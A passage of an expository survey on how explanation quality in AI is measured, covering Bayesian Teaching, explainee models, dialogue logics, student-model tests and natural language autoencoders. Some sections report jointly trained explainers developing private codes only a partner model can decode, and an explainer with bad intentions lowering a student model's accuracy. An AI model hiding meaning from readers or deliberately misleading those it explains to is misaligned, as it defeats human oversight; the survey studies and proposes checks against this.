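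This reply shows that explanations are more flexible than orders, but not that the score measures understanding. If Bob knows that Alice assumed he wanted to save his house, he can infer from her advice that thatch burns and use this to commit insurance fraud. If Alice knows his real goal, the reply doesn't apply. Harding and colleagues accept that someone with a particular decision in mind could often just ask what to do.

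The experimental evidence also doesn't rule out that participants understood the explanations as advice. To calculate relevance, Kirfel and colleagues assume that the teammate will influence whichever switch the explanation names. Their model would make the same predictions about relevance if participants had understood "because the blue switch turned on" as a polite way of saying "press the blue button".

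The random heatmaps are harder to dismiss, because they raised accuracy by 7 points even though the highlighted words were chosen at random and carried no information about how the AI had reached its answer. Perhaps the highlighting made people read the reviews more carefully or trust the AI's answers more. Either would be a benefit that belongs in the behavioural value, but neither would mean that people had learned the AI's reasons. Guo and colleagues might not see this as a problem, since they want explanations to improve decisions and are not trying to measure understanding for its own sake. They point out that telling people how accurate a system is, which explains none of its predictions, may help them more than an explanation does.

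A researcher who does want to measure understanding could test decisions that the explainer did not have in mind. Suppose Bob also owns a thatched barn in a region that never has droughts. The barn is safe, because a fire needs both thatch and a drought. "Replace your roof" doesn't help him decide about the barn, and "because of the roof" would probably lead him to replace its thatch unnecessarily. "Because thatch burns in a drought" gives him the right answer for both buildings, although it scores no higher than "because of the roof" if we ask only about his house.

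## How can an explainer work out what this explainee knows and will infer?

Alice can pick the right answer for Bob only if she knows what he already believes about thatch and what he will conclude from anything she might say. So far, our examples have stated these facts. A real explainer has to rely on an explainee model, her representation of the explainee's beliefs and likely reactions. Researchers have tried choosing a fixed model in advance, estimating the model from the explainee's past behaviour, and revising it during a conversation.

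### Choosing the most helpful example

Bayesian Teaching starts with a belief that the explainee should reach and a set of possible explanations, which are often examples. The explainer favours the ones most likely to lead the explainee to that belief. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write this as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) × P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) × P(x′)

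Here Θ is the target belief and x is a possible explanation. P_L(Θ | x) is the explainee model, which gives the probability that the explainee (the "learner") will assign to Θ after seeing x. P(x) is a starting preference, which can favour explanations that are simple or easy to produce. The sum runs over all possible explanations, and P_T(x | Θ) is the probability that the explainer (the "teacher") chooses x.

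Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the bank's classifier uses the age of a person's account or the person's own age. He gives each rule a probability of 50% and expects the classifier to follow its rule 90% of the time. The classifier actually uses account age, and the bank can show him one past decision to convince him of this. The bank starts with no preference between the two decisions in the table.

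| Past decision | Probability if the rule is account age | Probability if the rule is the applicant's age | His belief in the account-age rule afterwards | Probability that the bank chooses this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 25-year-old with old accounts got a loan | 90% | 10% | 90% | 64% |
| A 60-year-old with old accounts got a loan | 90% | 90% | 50% | 36% |

The 64% is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5). The auditor learns nothing from the 60-year-old's loan, because either rule would have approved it. The equation still gives this example a probability of 36%, because it makes the probability of choosing an example proportional to how well that example should work. An explainer who only wants the best example can choose the one with the highest score.

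According to Yang and colleagues, other methods of explaining AI also have an explainee model, even if their designers never state it. Explaining with LIME's feature scores, for example, means assuming that the explainee can work out from them how the AI system would treat similar cases. Yang and colleagues want researchers to state such assumptions so that they can test them separately from the rest of the method.

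### Testing the method on people

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tried the method on people who had to predict how a version of ResNet-50, a neural network for recognising images, would classify photographs. On each trial, participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one the network had chosen. Some saw no other images. Others also saw two example images from each category, maps highlighting the parts of an image that had influenced the network, or both. The experiment had 15 conditions, which also varied the labels and the design of the maps.

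The explainee model was a copy of the same network, and it had to choose between the two categories after seeing only the four examples. For each photograph, the researchers had about a million possible sets of four examples, and they calculated how likely each set was to lead the copy to the AI's answer. "Helpful" sets scored above 80%. "Random" sets were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so some were misleading. To make the maps, the researchers covered random parts of an image in 1,000 ways and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those with which the network gave the category a higher probability.

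The analysis covered 631 people, who each judged 150 photographs and never learned whether their guesses were right. The AI had classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. The table compares 66 participants who had labels, helpful examples and maps with 76 who had only the photograph and the labels. It also includes two imaginary participants.

| | Correct guesses when the AI was right | Correct guesses when the AI was wrong | All photographs |
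|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who always recognises the object and assumes the AI does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Participants without an explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Participants with the full explanation | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that people expect the AI to judge as they would, a tendency they call belief projection. They support this with ratings from seven people who said which pairs of categories they could tell apart. When a pair was familiar, participants were better at predicting the AI's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. For example, someone who can easily tell a barn from a flagpole doesn't expect the AI to confuse them.

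The same behaviour could also be a sensible guess. Participants knew only that a "robot" had learned to classify images and sometimes made mistakes. If they took this to mean that it was usually right, their best strategy without other information was to name whatever they saw in the photograph. They could not find out that the AI had misclassified two-thirds of the photographs.

The full explanation seems mainly to have made participants more suspicious of the AI. Without it, the odds that they named the true category were about 5.8 to 1 when the AI was right and 2.1 to 1 when it was wrong. With it, the odds fell by a similar proportion in both cases, to 3.7 to 1 and 1.3 to 1. So participants expected more mistakes whether the AI was right or wrong, but were hardly better at telling which photographs it had got wrong. Their scores rose because the AI had made so many mistakes. If it had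 been wrong on fewer than about 36% of the photographs and participants had behaved in the same way, the explanation would have lowered their scores. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the score would have fallen from 80% to 75%.

Comparing helpful examples with random ones is a better test of Bayesian Teaching, because both groups saw the same number of images. Participants with helpful examples predicted the AI's answers better than those with random ones when the AI was right, but there was no significant difference when it was wrong. The explainee model's scores also predicted how well a set of examples would work on people, but only when the AI was right. Across all the conditions, participants who saw examples did no better than participants who saw none.

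The explainee model may have failed on the AI's mistakes because it assigned the two categories equal probability before it received the examples. A person looking at a barn already thinks it is more likely to be a barn than a flagpole. The model therefore left out belief projection, which people would need the most help to overcome when the AI is wrong.

### Estimating who will benefit from an explanation

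The image study used one explainee model for everybody. Saha, Hase and Bansal (*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, 2023) instead estimated a model of one particular explainee from its past answers. Explainer and explainee were both language models, usually a larger and a smaller one, which they call "teacher" and "student". The explainee answered reasoning questions, and the explainer could send explanations for only a certain percentage of them, called its budget. The explainee answered the rest without help.

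To decide which questions to explain, the explainer first saw a few of the explainee's earlier answers, both with its own reasoning and with the explainer's explanations. For each new question, it then predicted how much probability the explainee would give to the correct answer in each case. The expected utility of explaining is the difference:

Expected utility = predicted confidence with the explanation − predicted confidence without it

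The explainer uses its budget on the questions with the highest expected utility. Suppose it can answer only one of these three questions (the numbers are invented).

| Question | Predicted confidence without an explanation | Predicted confidence with one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| B | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| C | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

The explainer should explain B. An explainer that helped wherever the explainee was weakest would choose A, where an explanation would help little. One that looked only for the best result would choose C, which the explainee would probably get right anyway. In the experiments, too, ranking questions by the difference worked better than ranking them by either prediction alone. Ranking them by the explainer's own confidence didn't work well, because that confidence doesn't measure what the explainee can do.

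The main results are for yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The explainee was Flan-T5-Large, a model with 780 million parameters, and the explainer was the larger Flan-T5-XL.

| How the explainer chose questions | Share of questions explained | Explainee's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explained nothing | 0% | 58% |
| Highest expected utility | 40% | 71% |
| Explained everything | 100% | 63% |
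| Highest actual utility, as reported by the explainee | 20% | 76% |

Explaining every question did worse than explaining 40% of them, because the explainer also made mistakes and could persuade the explainee to abandon a correct answer. Choosing which questions to explain by expected utility raised accuracy by up to 7 points, even when the explainer could explain only 20% of them.

However, the explainer needed the correct answers to calculate these utilities. When it had to use its own answers, the gain with a 20% budget fell from 7 points to 2. Much of the 7-point gain may therefore have come from the explainer knowing when its own explanations were wrong, rather than from understanding the explainee. A stronger explainer depends less on having the correct answers. When LLaMA-65B used its own answers to choose what to explain to the much smaller model LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose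 by up to 5 points.

Saha and colleagues also tried to adapt the wording of explanations to the explainee. They showed the explainer human explanations that had turned this explainee's wrong answers into right ones, and asked it to write new explanations. Compared with showing the explainer randomly chosen human explanations, this raised Flan-T5-Large's accuracy by about 2 points with a 20% budget. LLaMA-7B gained 2.4 points, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Predicting which questions to explain thus had clearer benefits than adapting the explanations to the explainee.

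Some of the benefit extended to questions the explainer had not explained. In another experiment, LLaMA-65B chose and explained two questions in each of five rounds, and LLaMA-7B then answered new questions without help. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when it saw the same kind of questions with answers but no explanations. When it learned from its own explanations, its accuracy fell over the rounds.

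Researchers have since built far more capable models, so these figures from 2023 show that the rule can work but not how much it would help today. They also measure how well the explainee learned to answer questions about the world, whereas the image study measured how well people who looked at photographs could predict the AI.

### Learning from "I don't follow"

An explainer who can talk to the explainee doesn't have to predict everything in advance. In *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, Luo, Studer and Dastani describe a logic in which the explainee marks each statement of an explanation with a yes or a no, and the explainer uses the marks to work out what the explainee can justify. In this logic, an explanation is a tree of statements, where some are starting points and the others follow from the statements before them. The explainee understands the explanation if she already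 has a justification for every starting point and every step from one statement to the next.

In their example, a user asks a chatbot why she should drink more water. The chatbot knows only that she is sick, and explains that she is sick, that sickness can lead to fluid loss, and that drinking more water replaces the fluid. If she answers yes for a later statement, she can follow the whole explanation up to that point. If she answers no, something is missing in that step or an earlier one, so every later answer must also be no.

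| Sick | Fluid loss | Drink water | What the chatbot learns | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She understands the whole explanation | |
| Yes | Yes | No | She can't get from fluid loss to drinking water | |
| Yes | No | No | She can't get from sickness to fluid loss | Whether she could get from fluid loss to drinking water |
| No | No | No | She has no justification for believing that she is sick | Whether she could follow either step |

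She either can or can't justify the starting point and each of the two steps, which makes eight possible combinations, but she can give only four sets of answers. If she answers yes, no, no, as in the example, the chatbot can't tell from the final no whether she knows that people who lose fluid should drink. It could find out by asking whether she would accept the last step if she took the fluid loss for granted, but the logic doesn't include such questions.

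A "no" that follows an earlier one is ambiguous, and the explainer learns nothing new from it in either version of the logic. In the first version, *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023), the explainer ignores it. In the extended version, the explainer concludes that the explainee lacks at least one of the starting points or steps so far, which it already knows from the earlier answer.

The explainer next discards every explanation that contains something the explainee is known to be unable to justify. Among the rest, it prefers the explanation with the fewest parts that she might not be able to justify, and then the one with the fewest steps. It can fill the gap in its previous explanation or start again. In the example, a full account of how sickness causes fluid loss would be too complicated, so the chatbot says that being sick can make her thirsty and that she should drink more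 as a result. She answers yes to every part, and the conversation ends.

Luo and colleagues prove that the explainer can always reach such an ending if it knows at least one explanation that the explainee would understand. The proof assumes that there are finitely many explanations and that the explainee's answers are true. True answers never lead the explainer to discard an explanation that would work, so the explainer eventually finds one.

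The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because in Luo and colleagues' logic the explainee can't learn a new premise by being told it. Bob, who slept through the rain, has no justification for believing that it rained. If Mary explains the wet floor by saying "it rained last night", he has to mark the statement with a no, and her explanation fails. An explanation in this logic can only connect things that the explainee could already justify separately, so the logic suits proofs in a mathematics lesson better than explanations that report new facts. Shvo and colleagues' definition can handle Bob's case because it allows him to revise his beliefs.

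### Letting the explainee ask questions

The explainee's part in that conversation is to mark statements. Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, give her more to do. They extend a system by the philosopher Douglas Walton, and set rules for what each party may say and when:

- The explainer states a fact that both parties accept, and the explainee asks for an explanation.
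- The explainer either offers one or admits that it has none.
- The explainee says that she understands, that she doesn't understand a particular part, or that the explanation as a whole makes no sense to her.
- If she names a part, she can ask for an explanation of that part, and the same rules apply to the answer.

Either party can return to an earlier point. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because her credit score was too low, she can ask a few questions about why the score was low, then go back and ask for a different explanation of the refusal.

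The system keeps a list of everything the explainee has asked about but not yet understood. An explanation may not contain anything on this list, which prevents circular answers. If the applicant has asked about both the refusal and her low score, the bank can't explain the score by saying that it refused her. A second list contains the statements the explainer has committed itself to, and can be used to detect contradictions between explanations.

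The explainee may also doubt that part of an explanation is true. The two parties can then switch to an argument, in which the explainer has to give reasons for the disputed statement. If the explainer wins, the statement is removed from the list of things the explainee has not understood. This confuses accepting a statement with understanding it, because the applicant could accept on good evidence that her accounts are 73 months old and still not know why that matters to a bank.

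Arioua and Croitoru prove that the dialogue ends if the explainer has finitely many explanations and each has finitely many parts, but it could still take a very long time. If every fact has three possible explanations with three parts each, the upper limit on the number of moves roughly triples with each further level of "why". The rules also don't specify which explanation to try first, so the explainer would need something like Luo and colleagues' order of preference.

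Arioua and Croitoru count a dialogue as successful if the list of things not understood is empty at the end. They admit that this doesn't guarantee real understanding, and mention Walton's suggestion that the explainer could examine the explainee afterwards. Under their rules, unlike in everyday conversation, an explainee who has said that she understands an explanation can't later reject it, because they assume that she speaks only when she is sure. They recognise that people can have an illusion of understanding, but leave it out for simplicity.

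Both this system and Luo and colleagues' logic come with proofs and worked examples, but neither paper tests its method on people. The proofs show that a conversation will end if the parties follow the rules and report their understanding correctly. Hase and Bansal's study gives reason to doubt that people can report it correctly, because users' ratings matched their predictions poorly.

### Explanations that a language model adapts as it goes

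Formal dialogues need a complete list of statements and steps, which few explainers have. A language model can answer questions that nobody listed in advance, so it could in principle hold such a conversation about almost anything. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a language model talks with a user over several turns, estimates what the user understands, and uses that estimate to improve the user's understanding of the model itself.

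In *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, Liu, Li and Briskin (2026) propose a similar idea for explaining data. A journalist or a security team would specify what to explain and to whom, and an AI agent would then produce the text, charts and simulations as the reader used them. One of their examples is a finding that coffee may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. A member of the public would read about how compounds in coffee may help the body use insulin, and could ask what insulin does. A doctor would see the size of the effect, and a researcher could rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

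The agent would start with a description of the audience, such as "a doctor" or a stated level of education, and revise it based on the reader's questions and actions. The initial description applies to a whole group of people, so only the revisions would fit the explanation to one reader. Liu and colleagues doubt that current chatbots' memory features are good enough for this, since a chatbot may remember what a user said but be unable to tell what the user knows from what they have misunderstood.

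Checking the reader's progress is another unsolved problem. The agent could infer it from what the reader does, but a few clicks and questions may not be enough evidence. It could test the reader, but this might interrupt the explanation. Liu and colleagues also want the agent to steer readers away from tangents and to end the session once they have understood. That makes sense when the journalist and the reader have the same aim, but a reader with diabetes in the family may care more about the tangent, and an agent that follows the journalist's aim would steer her away from it.

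Liu and colleagues present a vision and a list of research questions, but they don't test a system. Only two of the methods in this section have evidence from experiments. Yang and colleagues tested Bayesian Teaching on people, and Saha and colleagues tested their rule on other language models.

### When the explainee model is wrong

Shvo and colleagues proved that an explainer whose beliefs about the explainee are accurate enough will choose the best explanation, but their theorem doesn't cover how much worse the explanation gets when those beliefs are wrong. Some mistakes don't change which explanation is best. If the auditor initially gave the account-age rule a probability of 20% instead of 50%, seeing the loan to the 25-year-old would raise it to 69%, and seeing the loan to the 60-year-old would leave it unchanged. The bank should show him the same example either way, so it doesn't need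 to know exactly how suspicious he is.

The bank makes a more serious mistake if it overlooks a rule that the auditor has in mind. Suppose he also suspects that the classifier favours people from wealthy families, and gives each of the three rules a probability of one third. He thinks a 25-year-old with old accounts probably had parents rich enough to open them early. The bank still assumes he is choosing between the other two rules.

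| Past decision | Probability if the rule is account age | If the rule is the applicant's age | If the rule is family wealth | Belief in the account-age rule that the bank expects | His actual belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 25-year-old with old accounts got a loan | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 47% |
| A 60-year-old with new accounts didn't get a loan | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 60% |

The two examples look equally good to the bank. If it shows him the 25-year-old's loan, it will think he is nearly convinced, but he will find the wealth theory just as likely as the truth. The example will also have raised the probability he gives the wealth theory from 33% to 47%.

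Yang, Folke and Shafto warn that an inaccurate explainee model will produce unreliable and confusing explanations. The auditor's case suggests that the inaccuracy can also be hard to notice, because he may not feel confused. If the bank asks whether he understood the example, he can honestly say yes. If it asks whether the classifier would refuse a 60-year-old with new accounts, he will probably say yes again, since he now gives a refusal a probability of 67%. An auditor with only the first two rules in mind would give it 82%. Both would answer correctly, so the bank would have no reason to revise its model.

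In Saha and colleagues' study, the explainee's accuracy peaked at 71% when the explainer had to predict the explainee's confidence, and at 81% when the explainee reported its true confidence. Better predictions could therefore have raised peak accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. More accurate predictions do not always make an explainer safer, though, since Saha and colleagues also found that an explainer with bad intentions could use its predictions to lower the explainee's accuracy.

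An explainer who isn't sure which model is right can use several at once, just as Harding and colleagues' explainer weighs the different decisions Bob might face. If the bank thinks the auditor is as likely as not to have the wealth theory in mind, it can average his expected belief over both possibilities. The 25-year-old's loan then scores 69% and the 60-year-old's refusal 75%, so the bank should show him the refusal. This only works if the bank has already thought of the wealth theory, and the easiest way to learn about it may be to ask the auditor what else he suspects.

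## Can a trained model stand in for the explainee?

Saha and colleagues used a language model as the explainee, so they needed no human participants. Other researchers use student models to save time and money. Hase and Bansal could show each of their participants only 16 or 32 examples, whereas a model can train on thousands. Researchers can also repeat the test with a fresh copy of the model that has never seen an explanation. But a model may succeed with explanations that a person can't use.

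### Guessing the verdict from a few words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, describe explanation as a game with three parts. A classifier reads a text, such as a film review, and labels it positive or negative. The explainer sees the review and the label, and picks out a few words. The explainee, which they call the "layperson", sees only those words, in no particular order, and has to guess the label. The score is the communication success rate:

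CSR = share of texts x for which L(E(x, C(x))) = C(x)

Here C(x) is the classifier's label, E(x, C(x)) is the explainer's message and L is the layperson's guess. The guess has to match the classifier's label even when the classifier is wrong about the review.

Their layperson is a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. They chose a simple model because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. With ten words per film review, the layperson recovered 67% of the labels from words chosen at random. It recovered 86% from the words to which the classifier's output was most sensitive, and 93% from the words with the highest attention, which is the weight the classifier gives each word when processing the review. As messages got longer, the success rate rose at first and then fell, because an explainer that passes on the whole review reveals nothing about how the classifier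 processed it.

A high score doesn't require the layperson to understand the classifier. Anyone who receives the words "dull", "wooden" and "refund" can guess that the label was negative, but might be unable to predict how the classifier would treat a sarcastic review.

### When a message works as a code

Suppose the explainer sends "the" when the label is positive and "of" when it is negative, which it can almost always do because nearly every review contains both words. A layperson model trained alongside this explainer will learn the code and guess every label correctly, even though the messages contain no reason for any of them. This is an extreme case of leakage. Leakage also gave "The answer is True" a high score when Jiang and colleagues measured rationales in bits.

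Treviso and Martins had to guard against such codes when they trained an explainer and a layperson together to maximise the success rate. They banned 127 common words, including "the", but the ban alone would not be enough, because the explainer could still use "film" for one label and "movie" for the other. They also rewarded the explainer for reproducing the classifier's internal state and limited how often it could see the label, to 20% of the time by the end of training.

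To detect codes, they measured the entropy of the explainer's vocabulary, which is low when it keeps sending the same few words. When the explainer could always see the label by the end of training, the success rate on film reviews reached 99.9% and the entropy fell to 3.7. Other explainers had entropies above 9. If these figures are in bits, an entropy of 3.7 is equivalent to an even choice among 13 words, and an entropy above 9 to one among more than 500. When access to the label was limited to 20%, the entropy was 6.1 and the success rate was still 98.5%.

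Two human annotators then replaced the model and judged 200 texts for each of two tasks. In the second task, the classifier decides how two sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. The layperson sees the second sentence and a few words from the first.

| Explainer | Film reviews, model as layperson | Film reviews, people | Sentence pairs, model as layperson | Sentence pairs, people |
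|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention | 93% | 89% | 77% | 72% |
| Explainer trained together with the layperson | 99% | 97% | 94% | 58% |

On film reviews, the jointly trained explainer did better than the other explainers with both the model and human laypeople. On sentence pairs, it did best with the model but worst with people, presumably because its words had taken on meanings that only the model could decode. The entropy check did not detect this, since entropy on sentence pairs was 9.8, about the same as for other explainers. Entropy was unusually low on film reviews, where people understood the messages very well, perhaps because a few words such as "awful" are enough to determine many verdicts.

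Genuine explanations can give away the answer too. "Poorly acted" is a good reason for a negative label, and it also reveals that the label was negative. As long as the explainee can see the message, its success rate can't be used to tell whether the message explains the label or only encodes it.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, solve this problem by withholding explanations during the test. They call the model being explained the "teacher", whereas Saha and colleagues used that word for the explainer. Two copies of a student model learn to predict the teacher's outputs from the same examples, but only one of them gets an explanation with each example. Both then make predictions for new inputs without any explanations. The score is

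Gain = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them),

where A is the share of new inputs for which the student predicts the teacher's output.

Suppose the bank compares two ways of explaining its loan decisions. It trains students on 500 past applications and tests them on new ones. For comparison, it plays the explainer–layperson game with the same messages. All the numbers are invented.

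| Message with each past application | Guesses from the message alone | Predictions for new applications, with no messages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70% | |
| The factor that decided the case | 85% | 79% | 9 points |
| "Amber" for an approval, "slate" for a refusal | 100% | 70% | 0 points |

Using the code wins the game but doesn't help the student. During training, "slate" only means that the bank refused the application, which the student already knows. During the test, the student has no code words to read.

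The explainer could still cheat by sending all the teacher's weights, which would let the student copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words, and use some students built differently from the teacher.

The student also needs a way to learn from highlighted words. Training can either push its attention towards them or give it a second task of predicting which words the explainer would highlight. Pruthi and colleagues first tried both methods with words that people had highlighted in film reviews. With 600 reviews, pushing the student's attention towards these words raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. When the researchers removed highlights at random, accuracy fell as they removed more (correlation −0.72), so the score depended on the quality of the explanations.

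They then compared seven automatic methods for explaining a classifier of film reviews, each of which highlighted a tenth of the words. The methods often disagreed. LIME and attention, for example, shared only 15% of their highlighted words. The table gives the accuracy of two students with some of these methods and with two controls. One student is BERT, a pretrained language model, trained on 1,000 reviews with the attention method. The other is a BiLSTM, an older type of network, trained on 4,000 reviews with the second-task method.

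| Highlighted words during training | BERT student | BiLSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| A code (the first tenth of the review if positive, the next tenth if negative) | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients, which adds up each word's effect on the output | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Attention and integrated gradients did well with both students. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that codes can't score well on their test, and the BERT student did much worse with the code than with no highlights. But the code helped the BiLSTM student more than LIME did. Random highlights also raised the BiLSTM student's accuracy by 4.7 points, perhaps because having any second task changed how it learned. With 8,000 reviews, the gain from the code shrank to 0.6 points. Comparing explanations with random highlights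 would be safer than comparing them with none, and would reduce the 7-point gain from attention to 2.3 points.

The gain also depends on how much training data the student has. On a question-answering task, explanations raised a student's score by 7.9 points when it had 250 examples and made no difference when it had 16,000. The ranking of explanation methods depends on the student too. When Pruthi and colleagues ranked the methods using different students and ways of learning, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two common tests measure how the classifier's output changes when it is given only the highlighted words or only the remaining text, and both rank LIME first.

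### Training the explainer on the student's success

If a student's accuracy can score explanations, it can also train an explainer to produce better ones. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do this in a loop:

1. The student learns to match both the classifier's outputs and the explainer's highlights on a small set of examples.
2. The student predicts the classifier's outputs for other examples, without seeing the explainer's highlights.
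3. The explainer changes in whatever way would have reduced the student's errors.

The classifier itself stays the same throughout. In symbols, with φ for the explainer's settings and θ for the student's, the aim is to find

φ* = the φ that minimises the error of θ*(φ) on new examples,

where θ*(φ) is the student that results from training with the explanations φ produces. Finding φ* exactly would mean training a new student after every small change to the explainer. Fernandes and colleagues instead alternate between a small update to the student and a small update to the explainer.

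The classifier for film reviews has 48 attention heads, each of which distributes attention over the words in its own way. The explainer learns only how much weight to give each head, and it uses the same weights for every review. It therefore can't highlight different words just because the label is negative, which leaves little room for it to convey the label through a code.

| Explanations during training | Accuracy with 500 reviews | Accuracy with 2,000 reviews |
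|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Average of all attention heads | 83.0% | 90.1% |
| Average of the last layer's heads | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Learned weighting of the heads | 91.5% | 92.8% |

The learned explainer did much better than the others when the student had few reviews. The improvement was smaller for image classification, where a student with 2,250 images reached 83.1% with the learned explainer, 82.5% with the average of all heads and 81.2% with no explanations. On a third task, predicting translation quality, a simple gradient method did slightly better than the learned explainer when the student had the most data.

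Fernandes and colleagues also checked how closely the learned explanations resemble human ones. On film reviews, the words they highlighted were closer to those people had marked than the words highlighted by any other automatic method. Three volunteers ranked explanations of image classifications by how well they matched the way they would explain a similar decision themselves, and put the learned ones first. But nobody tested whether these explanations helped people predict the classifier. A classifier can reach its decisions in ways that no person would, and an explanation that resembles a human one could hide this.

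### Describing the inside of a language model

The same design works for explaining parts of a network as well as its outputs. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to each piece of text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps. First, GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activations and writes a description of the neuron. It then uses the description to simulate the activations. Finally, a score measures how closely the simulated activations match the real ones.

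InfoQ (2023) gives the example of a neuron described as finding "phrases related to community". If the neuron responds only to the word "community", the simulation will wrongly predict activity at "neighbours" and "town hall", and the score will fall. One description has to cover many passages, so it can't contain a separate code for each, which makes leakage less of a danger here than in the explainer–layperson game.

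OpenAI published a description and a score for every neuron in GPT-2. It acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and more capable explainers got higher average scores. A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that GPT-4 is bad at simulating the neuron from it, or that the neuron doesn't do anything a short sentence can capture.

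In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues proposed natural language autoencoders, which describe the whole pattern of activations in one layer of a network at a single point in a text. This pattern is a long list of numbers, or vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines the two parts. The verbalizer turns the vector z into a description v, and the reconstructor turns v back into a vector AR(v). The verbalizer's reward is

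r = −2 × (1 − cos(z, AR(v))),

where cos measures how similar the two vectors' directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, which gives the highest possible reward of 0.

The verbalizer is an explainer that trains together with its explainee and sends a new message for every case, as in the version of Treviso and Martins's game that produced unreadable messages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the description takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. To stabilise training, the developers first train both parts on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. This probably helps keep the descriptions in readable English, but it also encourages the verbalizer to describe the text rather than what the network is doing with it.

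The description "a letter about a refused loan, addressed to a woman in Leeds" might be enough to pick out one vector among many without revealing whether the network was checking the grammar at that point or working out why the bank refused her. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev found that descriptions picked out the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle of description and reconstruction works, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers trained directly on the vectors were better at sorting them into categories.

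One way to look for a private code is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that didn't train with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the two reconstructors using the score

r̃ = (similarity to the right vector − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the floor is the average similarity to a wrong vector. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the verbalizer's partner reaches a similarity of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.6. If an independent reconstructor reaches only 0.55 with the same descriptions, its score is 0.1, and most of what the pair communicated was probably private. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also examines the individual claims in each description, since one true claim can raise the score of a description that is otherwise false. It asks whether each claim is true of the vector and has a basis in it.

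There is also evidence that descriptions contain information outsiders can read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the model Qwen3-8B could identify attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. It got either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. But the verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of Qwen3-8B, so it was not a fully independent reader. The result also doesn't show that the network uses the writer's native language for anything.

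### Do different stand-ins agree?

If student models are good substitutes for people, different kinds of student should give similar results for the same explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares two kinds. The models being explained answered questions about Wikipedia passages. In the first test, a judge (the language model GPT-5-mini) saw a passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It did this both with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much the explanations increased the percentage of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points averaged across three models.

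| Explanation of the first answer | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 21.5 |
| The sentence that influenced the answer most | 13.8 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 3.5 |
| The most influential part of the passage, in another model's fluent wording | 2.1 |
| The word that influenced the answer most | −0.3 |

In the second test, Hong and Roth followed Pruthi and colleagues by training one student on a model's answers and another on its answers and explanations, then comparing the students' predictions when neither had explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was the only type of explanation that consistently improved the student. Influential sentences had helped the judge a great deal but did not consistently help the student. One likely reason is that such a sentence helps with other questions about the same passage but reveals little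 about how the model handles other passages.

Hong and Roth also report how well improvements on the two tests correlate for each type of explanation. The correlation was strongest for step-by-step reasoning, and weak or negative for influential sentences and words. This is weak evidence, because each correlation seems to rest on only six pairs of numbers (three models and two closely related ways of scoring an answer). The correlations also measure whether a given type of explanation works best for the same models on both tests, not whether the same type works best on both. The more informative result is that a type of explanation can help the judge without reliably helping the student.

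Even step-by-step reasoning succeeds only partly by giving insight into the model. When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama-3's reasoning and asked it to predict Llama-3's answers, its predictions improved by 24 points. When the judge used the same reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, its predictions still improved by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

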